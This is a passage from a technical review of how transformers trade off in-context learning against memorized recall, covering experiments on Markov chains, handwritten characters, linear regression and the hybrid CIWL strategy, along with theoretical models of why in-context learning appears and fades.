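$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K).$$

ΔL is how much lower the training loss is for memorizing, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorizing. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each strategy needs and take the size of the smallest file. The memorizing strategy must include all K tasks, so its file grows with K. A fitted exponent converts file size into the penalty, and γ and α are the other two fitted numbers.

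Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. The first term grows with training, and the two strategies have equal weight at

$$t^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C(K)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time before the network memorizes. Adding tasks therefore delays memorization more than proportionally. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in a task where each sequence consists of independent draws from one of K urns, so only the counts of single items matter. A one-layer transformer formed no induction head on this task but still generalized first and memorized later, so the change to memorizing does not depend on that circuit.

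For the urns, the formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the formula to extend to the four strategies for Markov chains, but did not test this.

The two accounts may differ for very large numbers of chains. In the formula, the time to memorize is finite as long as memorizing has a noticeably lower loss. Gibson and colleagues calculate that ideal memorizing from pairs keeps its advantage over a wide range of K, so the formula gives no obvious reason for a limit at 7,000. A limit would follow if the network could not carry out the ideal strategy, as the capacity explanation proposes.

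The formula does not depend on the seed, so at 94 chains it would predict the same mixture of strategies for all 64 networks. If the weight on memorizing were one-half, every network's predictions should fall midway between the two strategies. In the induction-head measurements, however, nearly every network falls into one group or the other. The average over all 64 could still match the formula, so a good fit to the average would not show whether individual networks mix the strategies.

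The slowing experiment raises a related problem, because it moved the threshold without changing the loss or complexity of either strategy. Only the formula's three fitted numbers could account for the shift, though Wurgaft and colleagues do allow them to depend on how the network learns. Their account also applies only after a minimum amount of training, once simpler strategies have dropped out, and the early period in which the seed matters may come partly before that. The account suits the later drift into memorizing better, because the share of memorized chains rises gradually there and a single network uses a mixture of strategies. Fitting the three numbers separately to networks with different seeds would show whether the formula can describe the early split.

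## Training for longer: learning from context appears and then fades

Networks that switch to memorizing late in training on the Markov-chain task reach a lower loss than generalizing allows, so the switch is unsurprising. Singh and colleagues found a similar switch that is harder to explain. In-context learning (ICL) appeared and then faded in their networks, even though every training sequence contained the query's character with its label, so a network could always answer by copying that label.

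### A hundred times more training

Singh and colleagues kept the main settings of the original handwritten-character task and used only bursty sequences. They trained for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the original experiment. They stopped some runs early once the decline was clear.

Accuracy on the context probe peaked later than the point where the earlier experiment had stopped. It then fell slowly, while accuracy on the weights probe crept upward and the training loss kept falling. (Later work found that the strategy that replaces ICL in this task still makes some use of the context.)

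Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when some training sequences lacked a match for the query. When every sequence had a match, they saw no decline in 500,000 steps. The longer runs show that ICL had not yet peaked at that point.

Each experiment used two seeds, which gave similar results. Two runs are too few to rule out less common outcomes. If 30% of seeds kept ICL permanently, there would still be about a 50% chance that both runs lost it. But ICL also faded in most of the other settings that Singh and colleagues tried, so it is unlikely that a large minority of seeds keep it.

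The effect also occurs without images. Singh and colleagues replaced the characters with 3,200 classes of five tokens each, taken from the vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of language models. Whenever ICL appeared, it later faded, and it peaked lower and declined earlier than in the character task.

In-context learning (ICL) can also appear and fade in a shallow network. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP to sort points on a sphere into five classes. A set of five reference points determined the classes, and the training data used only m such sets. With m = 2, ICL barely appeared. With 4, 8 or 16 sets it appeared and faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was much more persistent. When ICL peaked, the attention weights resembled a known construction for learning from the examples in the context, but by the end of training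 they no longer did.

### What changes the peak and the decline

The table gives the effects that Singh and colleagues found in the character task.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline afterward |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent trend (18 layers peaked lower than 12) | About the same |
| Wider vectors | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
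| 160 drawings per class instead of 20 | Lower | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | ICL never appears | None |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | ICL still appears | None during the experiment |

More data does not always make ICL last longer. Singh and colleagues built two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly on the dataset with more classes, perhaps because each class appeared less often.

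The effect of width is harder to interpret, because wider vectors could make a network better at ICL. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on sequences that only copying could solve and others on sequences that only recall could solve. Extra width reliably improved recall but not copying. Better recall alone should make ICL fade sooner, so they conclude that the two circuits compete for room in the vectors that pass between layers, and that wider vectors reduce this competition. The evidence is indirect, because they did not observe the competition inside the network.

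L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, had the strongest effect. As Singh and colleagues increased it, the decline of ICL slowed and then stopped. Recall instead rose slightly and then faded, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing does. With a still stronger penalty, however, ICL faded again, even though accuracy on the weights probe never rose above zero. Competition from recall cannot easily explain this, but the penalty may have become strong enough to weaken copying directly.

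### How a penalty on attention could cause fading

Nguyen and Reddy derive fading from a penalty, which seems to contradict the finding that a penalty preserves ICL. In their simplified model, attention contributes a score w for the correct label and the MLP contributes a score m. Once attention has learned to find the match, and with a penalty of strength λ on w alone, the loss is approximately

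$$\mathcal{L}\approx c_3e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2},\qquad c_3=\left\langle e^{-m}\right\rangle.$$

The number c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize. It starts at about 1 and falls toward zero. A larger w reduces the first term but costs more in the second, and the best compromise satisfies

$$we^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when the MLP has memorized nothing. It falls to about 1.7 when c₃ reaches 0.01, and to about 0.09 when c₃ reaches 0.0001. Copying fades as the MLP memorizes, because large attention weights are still penalized but no longer reduce the loss by much.

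This takes a long time because copying also slows memorization. When w is 5.2, the MLP's learning signal is only about a hundredth of its initial strength. The penalty keeps that signal from vanishing, because the value of w that best balances error against the penalty leaves an error, c₃e⁻ʷ, equal to λw.

Differences in which weights are penalized explain much of the apparent contradiction. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues described earlier, penalizing the MLPs or the network that processes the images helped ICL last, but penalizing only attention did not. These results fit the model of Nguyen and Reddy, because a penalty on the parts that memorize should slow recall. A penalty on all the weights could then preserve ICL if it hinders memorization more than copying. Nguyen and Reddy point out that the effects of a single penalty on different circuits are hard to separate in a larger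 network.

The model does not explain the main result, though. ICL faded in the character task without a penalty, whereas Nguyen and Reddy need one to make it fade, so some other advantage must have favored recall.

### Copying that never becomes exact

The advantage may come from the imperfect matching that Singh and colleagues suspect. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* builds this kind of limit into its theory. Its copying predictor averages the labels in the context, with more weight on items that resemble the query, but it can favor one item over another by a factor of at most e^(2√B), where B is a fixed limit. If k of the L labels in the context are wrong, the loss from copying is at least

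$$\frac{k(1-C\varepsilon)}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt B}}+\varepsilon(C-1).$$

Here C is the number of possible labels and ε is a small probability that the predictor always leaves for each label. For recall, the loss above the best possible value is roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x},$$

where Nₓ is the number of times that item x has been the query in training. This falls toward zero, while the loss from copying cannot go below its minimum.

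Suppose there are two possible labels, and the context contains eight labels, one of which is wrong. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, copying has a loss of at least 0.02. If item x always has the same label, recall becomes more accurate than copying after roughly 120 encounters with x. Before that, copying can be the better choice. Rare items take longer to reach 120 encounters, so ICL lasts longer for them.

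For each input, the gate in this theory adds up the losses that recall and copying have had so far and moves toward the one with the smaller total. The gate's regret is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With standard gradient methods, regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of examples, so the average extra loss per example shrinks toward zero. The model therefore ends up doing about as well as the best recall predictor, and to do so it must stop copying wherever recall is clearly better.

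The theory leaves out the difficulty of learning to copy. It also assumes a fixed limit, B, on attention. If B could grow during training, the minimum loss from copying would shrink almost to zero, and the theory would give little reason for ICL to fade.

### Experiments with the gate's predictions

To test the theory, *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* trained two-layer transformers on random vectors from five common and five rare classes. The common classes supplied 90% of the queries. The context held a single labeled item, which belonged to the query's class in 90% of sequences. In the other 10%, the model had to recall the label from training.

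In experiments with five seeds and training sets of 64 to about a million examples, in-context learning (ICL) faded as the training set grew. It faded first for the common classes, so for a while the networks copied labels from the context for rare classes and recalled the labels of common ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, ICL survived in larger training sets but still eventually faded. When the researchers doubled the noise within each class, recall became unreliable and ICL never faded. A recurrent network showed the same general trends, although recurrent networks had failed to learn from context in the original character task. The context here held only one labeled item, so the network did not need to search a list.

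Another experiment is directly relevant to the disagreement with Singh and colleagues. The researchers removed the noise and made the context useful in every sequence, so that either recall or copying alone could solve the whole task. With one labeled item in the context, ICL showed no sign of fading after millions of steps. With two handwritten characters, one matching the query, ICL weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear.

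The imperfect-attention explanation fits this difference well. If the only label in the context is always the right one, a network can copy it without comparing any items, so imperfect matching does no harm. When the context contains two characters, some attention goes to the wrong one. But the two experiments also used different items and numbers of classes, so the extra label may not be the whole cause.

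One result, which the researchers call their most surprising, goes against the theory. When they added strong noise to the handwritten characters, a network trained only to recall never became more accurate than one trained on sequences with useful contexts. Under the theory, the gate should then have kept copying, but the ordinary transformer still lost ICL as the training set grew.

The type of noise in the labels should also matter. Suppose each item has a usual label that is wrong with probability p. If the context and the correct answer always share any error, copying is perfect and recall is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, recall is wrong with the same probability, but copying is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, copying is then wrong 18% of the time and recall 10%. ICL may therefore fade even when the examples in the context are useful.

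*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* also fine-tuned a language model, Gemini Nano 1, on eight questions about where a person lives. The researchers then told both the original and the fine-tuned model that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked the questions again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model answered "Kjheergg" four times, the memorized city twice and another name twice. Memorizing did weaken the use of context here. But the fine-tuning questions contained no useful context, so this is closer to training on sequences without a match than to the fading that Singh and colleagues found.

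### The same order in linear regression

Linear regression offers a cleaner test, because researchers can write down both the memorizing and generalizing solutions exactly. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each input x is a list of eight random numbers, and each output y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights make up the task, and the training data contain M different tasks.

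The generalizing solution is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate the weights from the earlier pairs while keeping them small. The memorizing solution averages the M training tasks, giving task tₘ a share proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. At the value of 0.125 in these experiments, a task whose total squared error is larger by 1 gets only about 2% as much weight. The memorizing solution thus uses the context to recognize a familiar task, like the memorizing networks in the Markov-chain experiments.

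With few tasks, networks went directly to the memorizing solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell as they approached ridge regression, then rose again as they memorized. With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended somewhere between the two solutions, and with 362 or more, they stayed with ridge regression until training stopped.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, the balance between two solutions depends on n times the difference in loss and on log n times the difference in complexity. Let Δℓ be how much lower the loss of the memorizing solution is, and Δλ how much greater its complexity is. The balance favors memorizing once

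$$\frac{\log n}{n}<\frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

If Δλ is 20 and Δℓ is 0.01, the switch happens at about 20,000 samples. If Δℓ is 0.005, it takes about 43,000. More training tasks make the memorizing solution more complex and shrink its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch.

Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by estimating how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. A solution counts as simple if the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss. As the theory requires, the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. The estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only partly implemented the memorizing solution.

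The formula predicts the order of events but not the number of training steps, because it comes from Bayesian inference, whereas transformers learn by gradually adjusting their weights. It also implies that memorizing eventually takes over for any finite number of tasks, but Carroll and colleagues did not see this happen with 362 or more tasks. They suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity and too little training, but could not decide between them.

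The loss-and-complexity account of Wurgaft and colleagues has the same difficulty. They too found temporary generalization in linear regression at intermediate numbers of tasks.

### Generalizing as an unfinished form of memorizing

Both accounts weigh two separate solutions against each other. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that linear regression needs only one. Suppose the task is a list of d weights, β, and each entry of an input x is random with a variance of 1/d. Leaving out the noise, y = β · x, so the average of y times x is β/d. A network can therefore estimate the weights from L pairs and apply them to the query:

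$$\hat y=\left(\frac{d}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_ix_i\right)\cdot x_{\text{query}}.$$

Each term multiplies three numbers from the input, so this formula is a polynomial of degree three. It works for new tasks because it contains no information about the training tasks. The memorizing solution contains approximately the same terms, plus higher-degree terms that pull the estimate toward the training tasks.

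The researchers analyzed kernel regression, a method that compares examples in a fixed way and cannot develop new internal features or circuits. It learns lower-degree terms first, so it starts by predicting from the average training task, then generalizes as it learns the degree-three terms, and finally memorizes as it learns the higher-degree terms. ICL thus appears and fades without any competition between circuits.

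The higher-degree terms depend on how the training tasks differ from a bell curve, for example in their skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (the weight of their tails). A large random set of tasks looks more like a bell curve than a small one, which explains why more tasks make generalization last. But a carefully chosen small set should work too. The researchers chose four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal variation in every direction. A network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks from these four and had not memorized the four after a billion samples.

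They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalized and later memorized. When the researchers made the set of tasks symmetric and reduced its kurtosis to 30% of the usual amount, memorization started later. In a symmetric set with no kurtosis, the transformers generalized throughout training. Making the sets symmetric also removed their skewness, so the fairest comparison is between the two symmetric sets. The timing still differed between them, so it depends on more than the number of tasks.

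These results explain fading in linear regression more completely than comparing two finished solutions does, because they also explain why the early solution generalizes. In the character task, however, copying is not obviously a simpler version of a lookup from characters to labels. The researchers expect the idea to extend to other tasks but do not show that it does.

### When recall comes first

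If networks acquire the easier strategy first, making recall easy enough should reverse the usual order. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested this with four-layer transformers on two tasks. In one, the network receives ten points on a sine wave and predicts another. In the other, it receives two handwritten characters, each labeled 0 or 1, and predicts the label of a query that matches one of them.

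The correct answers could change during training. The researchers varied how quickly the wave or the labels changed, and how accurate the examples in the context were. To measure a network's strategy, they gave it a context that contradicted the current training answers and compared its errors relative to each:

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}}+E_{\text{IWL}}}.$$

E_ICL is the error relative to the answer the context implies, and E_IWL is the error relative to the current training answer. The score is near 1 when the network follows the context and near 0 when it relies on its weights. Each setting had three seeds and 50,000 training steps.

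With characters whose labels never changed, networks first used the context and gradually shifted to recalling labels from their weights. With sine waves that changed at a moderate rate, they relied on their weights first and used the context later. Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. Copying a label from the context only requires comparing images, while recall requires memorizing the labels of 1,623 characters. For sine waves, storing one typical wave is easier than learning to fit a curve to new points.

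To measure how hard each strategy is to learn, the researchers trained networks on data that strongly favored one strategy and added up the loss over the whole run. A strategy that a network learns quickly has a small total. The total was smaller for in-context learning with characters and for recall with sine waves, which were the strategies that appeared first in those tasks. This measurement alone explains little, since it mostly restates which strategy is faster to learn.

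In a stronger test, Ku and colleagues made memorizing easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which reduces the number of training examples needed to encounter every character by a factor of about 26. The networks now relied on recall first, with a score below 0.2, and switched to the context later. Since the rest of the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the difficulty of memorizing determines which strategy comes first.

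The later switch to ICL probably has a different cause. Each label in this experiment changed about once every 2,000 steps, so stored answers kept going out of date, while labels in the context were right 95% of the time. The sine waves also changed, so neither experiment shows that a network will switch from recall to ICL when the correct answers stay the same.

Another complication in the sine-wave experiment is that waves that changed more slowly also stayed closer to the average. Each new wave was a weighted average of the previous one and a random one, and giving the previous one more weight had both effects. In the setting where recall came first, the waves' height and position varied only a third as much as those of the random waves. One stored wave was therefore a better guess than it would have been if the waves had changed slowly over their full range. The character labels do not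 have this problem, so they are better evidence.

### When should learning from context last?

The explanations make different predictions about ICL depending on whether recall or copying is more accurate once a network has learned both, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Equally accurate | Recall more accurate | Context more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on attention (Nguyen and Reddy) | Lasts without a penalty, fades with one | Not covered | Lasts unless the penalty is too strong |
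| Gate between recall and copying | No clear prediction | Fades | Lasts |
| Loss against complexity (Carroll and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues) | Lasts if copying is simpler | Fades, possibly after very long training | Lasts if copying is simpler |
| Learning cost (Ku and colleagues) | Lasts if copying is easier to learn | Fades | Lasts, or appears late |

For regression, the polynomial account predicts that any network able to learn the higher-degree terms will eventually memorize, although this could take an extremely long time. Limited capacity is probably why ICL lasts above the second Markov-chain threshold, and this explanation also fits Nguyen and Reddy's equations. If the MLP cannot memorize everything, c₃ never reaches zero, and attention remains useful even with a moderate penalty.

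The character task seems to belong in the first column, since copying and recall can both reach perfect accuracy. Most of the explanations would then allow ICL to last, at least without a penalty. Singh and colleagues suspect that recall has a slightly lower loss, which would explain both why ICL declines and why the decline takes tens of millions of steps.

Ku and colleagues found an apparent exception. When labels never changed and the labels in the context were always correct, their networks still strongly favored the context at the end of training. They suggest that ICL is easy to maintain or that recall is too hard to learn. But Singh and colleagues' longest runs were a thousand times longer, so a later decline remains possible.

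A direct test would be to train on the character task with attention fixed entirely on the matching characters and no penalty on the weights. If imperfect matching causes the decline, ICL should last. If it still fades, recall must have some other advantage.

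## A hybrid strategy that the two standard tests miss

When in-context learning (ICL) fades in the handwritten-character task, the network still answers its training sequences correctly but does poorly on the weights probe. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that such a network has stored which label belongs to each character, but can give that label only if the label appears somewhere in the context. They call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). A network that relies on it fails both the context probe and the weights probe.

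### One query, three strategies

The researchers shrank the task so that they could examine the network's individual parts. Each sequence contains two character-label pairs and a query, and one of the two characters always belongs to the query's class. There are 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs.

Suppose X has the label 23 in training, Y has 24, A has 51 and B has 60. The table shows how each strategy would answer the query X.

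| Sequence | ICL | Pure IWL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: X 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Context probe: X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 23, which does not count as an option | Guesses 0 or 1 |
| Weights probe: A 51, B 60, X ? | No match to copy | 23 | Fails, because 23 is missing |
| CIWL probe: A 23, B 60, X ? | Guesses 23 or 60 | 23 | 23 |
| Swapped labels: X 24, Y 23, X ? | 24 | 23 | 23 |

The new test, the CIWL probe, puts the correct label in the context but attaches it to the wrong character. Pure in-weights learning (IWL) would also pass this probe, so the evidence for CIWL is a high score here together with a very low score on the weights probe. At the end of training, the network chose the correct one of the two labels 98.7% of the time on the CIWL probe. On the weights probe, it was right about once in 1,250 queries, even after 16 times as much training. That is ten times the chance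 rate, but far too low to explain the CIWL score.

Tests on sequences with swapped labels showed that ICL dominated at first. The two strategies then coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By the end, the network almost always gave the label from training.

### The second layer stays and the first layer changes

In this task's induction head, the first layer copies each character into the next label's position, and the second layer finds the position that matches the query and copies its label.

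After the switch to CIWL, the second layer still does this, but the first-layer heads now attend from each label position to itself instead of to the character before it. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first layer turns each label into a vector that resembles its usual character, but they could not verify this directly. In the sequence with swapped labels, the query would match the position of 24 under ICL, because that position holds a copy of X, and the position of 23 under CIWL, because 23 is the usual label of X.

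The main evidence comes from combining weights from different points in the same training run. The researchers replaced the second layer and output weights in every saved version of the network with those from the end of training. After the initial flat period, ICL still rose and faded much as it had originally, even though the second layer now came from a network that relied on CIWL. When they instead fixed the first layer and input weights at their values from one point, the network kept behaving as it had at that point, regardless of which later second layer they added. These results show that the change is in the first half of the network. They don't show whether it is in the attention heads or the input weights, but the attention patterns suggest it is in the heads.

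Another test established that the second layer copies labels. The researchers left only one of its heads active and set by hand how much attention that head gave to each of the two labels. The network's answer followed these settings almost perfectly.

A single-layer network can also learn CIWL, but the two-layer network depended on its first layer. Accuracy on the CIWL probe fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to what the second layer matches with the query, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to what the second layer copies. Sharing the second layer with an induction head, which needs both contributions, would explain this dependence.

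The heads are hard to interpret one at a time. All eight second-layer heads attend to the correct label in the same way on average, but they can differ a lot on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention made that head more accurate on its own but often made the whole network worse. The researchers suggest that the heads store the 12,800 associations jointly because there are far too few heads to give each association its own.

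### Why learning from context needs the slower strategy

If CIWL eventually replaces ICL, it is not obvious why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues first tried making ICL the only possible strategy, by giving the characters new random labels in every sequence. The network made very slow progress, although one might expect ICL to develop faster without a competing strategy. They explain in a conference talk that the network's loss stayed near log 2 (about 0.69), the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context.

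The network learned quickly on the same data when the researchers gave it a fixed second layer from the end of an ordinary run. But that run had gone through a period of ICL, which might have shaped its second layer. They therefore trained another network on sequences like those in the CIWL probe, which ICL cannot solve, and reused its second layer. Weights taken after about 9.8 million to 31.5 million training sequences allowed ICL to develop. Earlier weights did not, presumably because the layer had not yet formed, and neither did later ones, probably because they had become too specialized.

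So learning CIWL builds a component that ICL can use. In ordinary training, though, ICL was already strong after about 3 million sequences, while CIWL alone needed 9.8 million to build a usable second layer. This suggests that the two strategies build the layer together, rather than CIWL finishing it before ICL develops.

The researchers also moved networks from the CIWL-only data to ordinary data. Networks that had trained only briefly on the CIWL-only data still went through a period of ICL, but those in which CIWL had fully formed did not. ICL can therefore appear only while CIWL is incomplete, which may be why ICL never appears on data that are easy to memorize.

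CIWL, however, can develop without ICL. When the researchers blocked the first layer from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed at nearly the usual pace. They also tested whether ICL appears only because some heads happen to start close to it. They identified the three first-layer heads that supported ICL and retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL still appeared, slightly later, using other heads.

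This cooperation may also explain why partly fixed labels shortened the plateau in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments. While learning to recall, the networks could have built parts that they then reused for general learning, though nobody has checked this in the digit networks.

### A formula with four vectors

To capture both cooperation and competition, Singh and colleagues wrote down a loss for four vectors, a, b, c and d:

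$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The stars mark target values, and ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each vector. The vector a represents the first-layer behavior that ICL needs, d represents the first-layer behavior that CIWL needs, and b and c represent the second layer, which both strategies share. Each strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. μ gives ICL a small lasting disadvantage, and α penalizes the first layer for combining both behaviors.

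Replacing each vector with a single number whose target is 1 makes the behavior easier to follow:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left((1-abc)^2+\mu\right)(1-dbc)^2+\alpha a^2d^2.$$

Near the start, when all four numbers are small and positive, training pushes b upward with a strength of about 2c(a + (1 + μ)d). Without CIWL, the strength would be only 2ca. If a and d are equal and μ is 0.1, CIWL makes the shared part develop roughly twice as fast.

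With μ and α both at 0.1, perfect ICL has a loss of 0.1 and perfect CIWL has a loss of 0. At the ICL solution, increasing d still lowers the loss, so d keeps growing. The last term then pushes a toward zero, and ICL fades. If μ is 0, both solutions have zero loss and the formula is bistable, so the strategy that forms first stays.

In the full simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each and d has 160, which makes CIWL slower to learn. ICL formed and then faded, as in the transformer. CIWL also had a brief, unexpected setback just as ICL neared completion. The researchers went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL probe and found a similar setback. This modestly supports the formula, since they had not designed it to produce that detail. The formula assumes the sharing, so the evidence for sharing has to come from the weight swaps.

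The formula also suggested that ICL would last if its disadvantage were removed. ICL normally has to match two different drawings of a character, while CIWL matches the query to a label that never varies. When the researchers changed the data so that the context contained exactly the same drawing as the query, ICL persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network with eight pairs per sequence, although it had not completely faded in the comparison run either. This supports the researchers' earlier suspicion that imperfect matching causes the decline.

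### Six runs and some exceptions

Singh and colleagues repeated the main experiment with six of the nine possible combinations of three seeds for the starting weights and three for the data. ICL appeared and then faded in all six runs. The data seed made almost no difference, while the starting weights changed the timing but not the general course. Three sets of starting weights are too few to rule out a less common outcome, and the detailed circuit analysis centers on one of the six runs.

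Simulations of the formula varied more. The timing and size of the changes differed across 12 seeds, and in some simulations the vectors never left the initial plateau.

Changes to the design mattered more than the seed. In this small network, ICL appeared only when the network learned its position encodings, not when it used either of two standard fixed encodings. With 1,600 classes of five drawings each, ICL never appeared and pure recall became somewhat stronger, especially in networks with MLPs. One network with MLPs, trained on 12,800 classes of five drawings, lost ICL and later regained it, so the researchers limited their main claims to networks without MLPs.

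### Shared or separate circuits

In the two-layer character task, ICL developed much more slowly on data that was impossible to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy's theory implies that ICL should develop fastest on such data, because they assume that copying and memorizing develop independently, and in their equations memorizing can only slow copying down.

A difference between the tasks could explain this. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, shared tokens let a single attention step do the copying, and recall needs no attention, so the two strategies have little in common. In the character task, ICL requires two coordinated layers. CIWL can help build the second, because it also involves finding a label in the context.

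Two layers do not guarantee cooperation, though. In the two-layer network of Musat and colleagues, the memorized lookup runs directly from the query to the output and shares none of the induction head's three directions. One of the 28 available directions would have let the query attend to its memorized partner in the context, much as CIWL does, but it was not among the four that grew. Vocabulary size may be the reason. A direct lookup is easy to learn for 16 common tokens, but with 12,800 labels it is much easier to choose between the two in the context.

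Strategies can also share the first layer instead of the second. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks, generalizing from pairs and memorizing from pairs use the same first layer.

The independence assumption gives quantitative predictions about the diversity threshold, the spread of acquisition times and the split between seeds. The four-vector formula predicts none of these, since it does not contain the number of items or the context length. It does explain why a network acquires a strategy that later fades, and why a competing strategy can speed up the acquisition. It is not a general theory of fading, since generalization also faded in the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, where no induction head formed.

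Sharing may also affect how strongly the outcome depends on the starting weights. In the three-layer network of Musat and colleagues, two of the three possible induction heads use the same first-layer step. As the researchers varied the starting weights, the outcome changed gradually between these two, but abruptly between either of them and the third, which uses the layers differently. If this holds more widely, sharp splits between seeds should be most common where strategies need the same layer to do different things.

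### Separate spaces for the context and the query

If sharing causes the conflict, a network that keeps the two kinds of information apart might learn both strategies. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the character task with eight pairs, first examining the vector that ordinary transformers produce for the query. In a network with strong recall, these vectors grouped by character and hardly changed with the context's labels. In one with strong ICL, they changed with the labels but did not group clearly by character.

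Their alternative network, CoQE, encodes the query without looking at the context. A separate transformer encodes the context. For label k, the score is

$$s_k=\omega_k\cdot\phi(x_q),$$

where φ(x_q) is the query's vector and ω_k is a vector for the label. The network stores one ω_k for every label, but replaces it with a vector computed from the context whenever that label appears there. If the context labels X with 0, the new vector for 0 should match X. If the context contains neither X nor its label 23, the stored vector for 23 is still available.

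The table gives average accuracy over five combinations of burstiness and skew, after 100,000 training steps. Chance is 50% on the context probe.

| Network | Number of weights | Context probe | Weights probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers, small image encoder | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
| Transformer, 4 layers, large image encoder | 2.0 million | 50.3% | 88.5% |
| CoQE, medium image encoder | 1.0 million | 88.7% | 79.2% |
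| CoQE, large image encoder | 2.0 million | 90.7% | 86.7% |

CoQE did well on both probes in most settings, whereas the transformers usually did well on at most one. Its weakest results were on the weights probe at a Zipf exponent of 2. Its two versions scored 63.1% and 67.9% there, while ordinary transformers scored about 98% or more.

Besides separating the two spaces, Chen and colleagues had to add random noise during training to the scores computed after the replacement. Without the noise, CoQE scored 99.6% on the weights probe but only 55.1% on the context probe, because the part that encodes the context stopped responding to it. Adding noise to an ordinary transformer did not help, so the improvement required both changes. The failure without noise fits Nguyen and Reddy's account well. Even when two strategies use separate representations, recall can remove the errors from which the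 network would learn to use its context.

The results suggest that the conflict can be avoided, at least for a while. Training covered only 2.4 million sequences, while the fading in the smaller task took about 20 million, so it is unclear whether CoQE would keep both abilities with longer training. The tables also give only one percentage per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues used only the two standard probes, so part of the comparison remains open. One four-layer transformer, trained on 90% bursty sequences without skew, scored 50.5% on the context probe and 15.1% on the weights probe. It may have learned little or relied on CIWL, and the CIWL probe would distinguish the two. Sequences with swapped labels would reveal less about CoQE, because its design replaces the stored vectors for both labels. A better test would label X with 0 and let the network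 choose among all labels, so that the stored vector for 23 competes with the new vector for 0.

The researchers also replaced the characters with tokens from the vocabulary of Llama language models, using groups of related tokens as classes. CoQE scored 65% to 80% on the context probe, where transformers stayed at chance, and lost only a few points on the weights probe. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on word problems that came with the necessary sums, and blocked the question from attending to the sums. This version was better than ordinary fine-tuning at using invented sums with letters. But they measured recall in that experiment by accuracy on ordinary problems whose answers were already in the input, which does not separate recall from reading the context. CoQE also needs its input divided into context and query, a fixed division that ordinary text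 lacks, and its theory covers only single-value answers.

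## Language models trained from different seeds

The networks described so far were trained on one kind of puzzle at a time. Language models learn many skills at once from ordinary text. Because training them is expensive, researchers usually train only one copy of each. To find out whether the seed also affects what a language model learns, they need many copies trained the same way from different seeds.

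The Pythia language models make it possible to compare models trained from different seeds at modest sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs per size to the original one, giving ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and the researchers saved 154 versions of it, called checkpoints, along the way.

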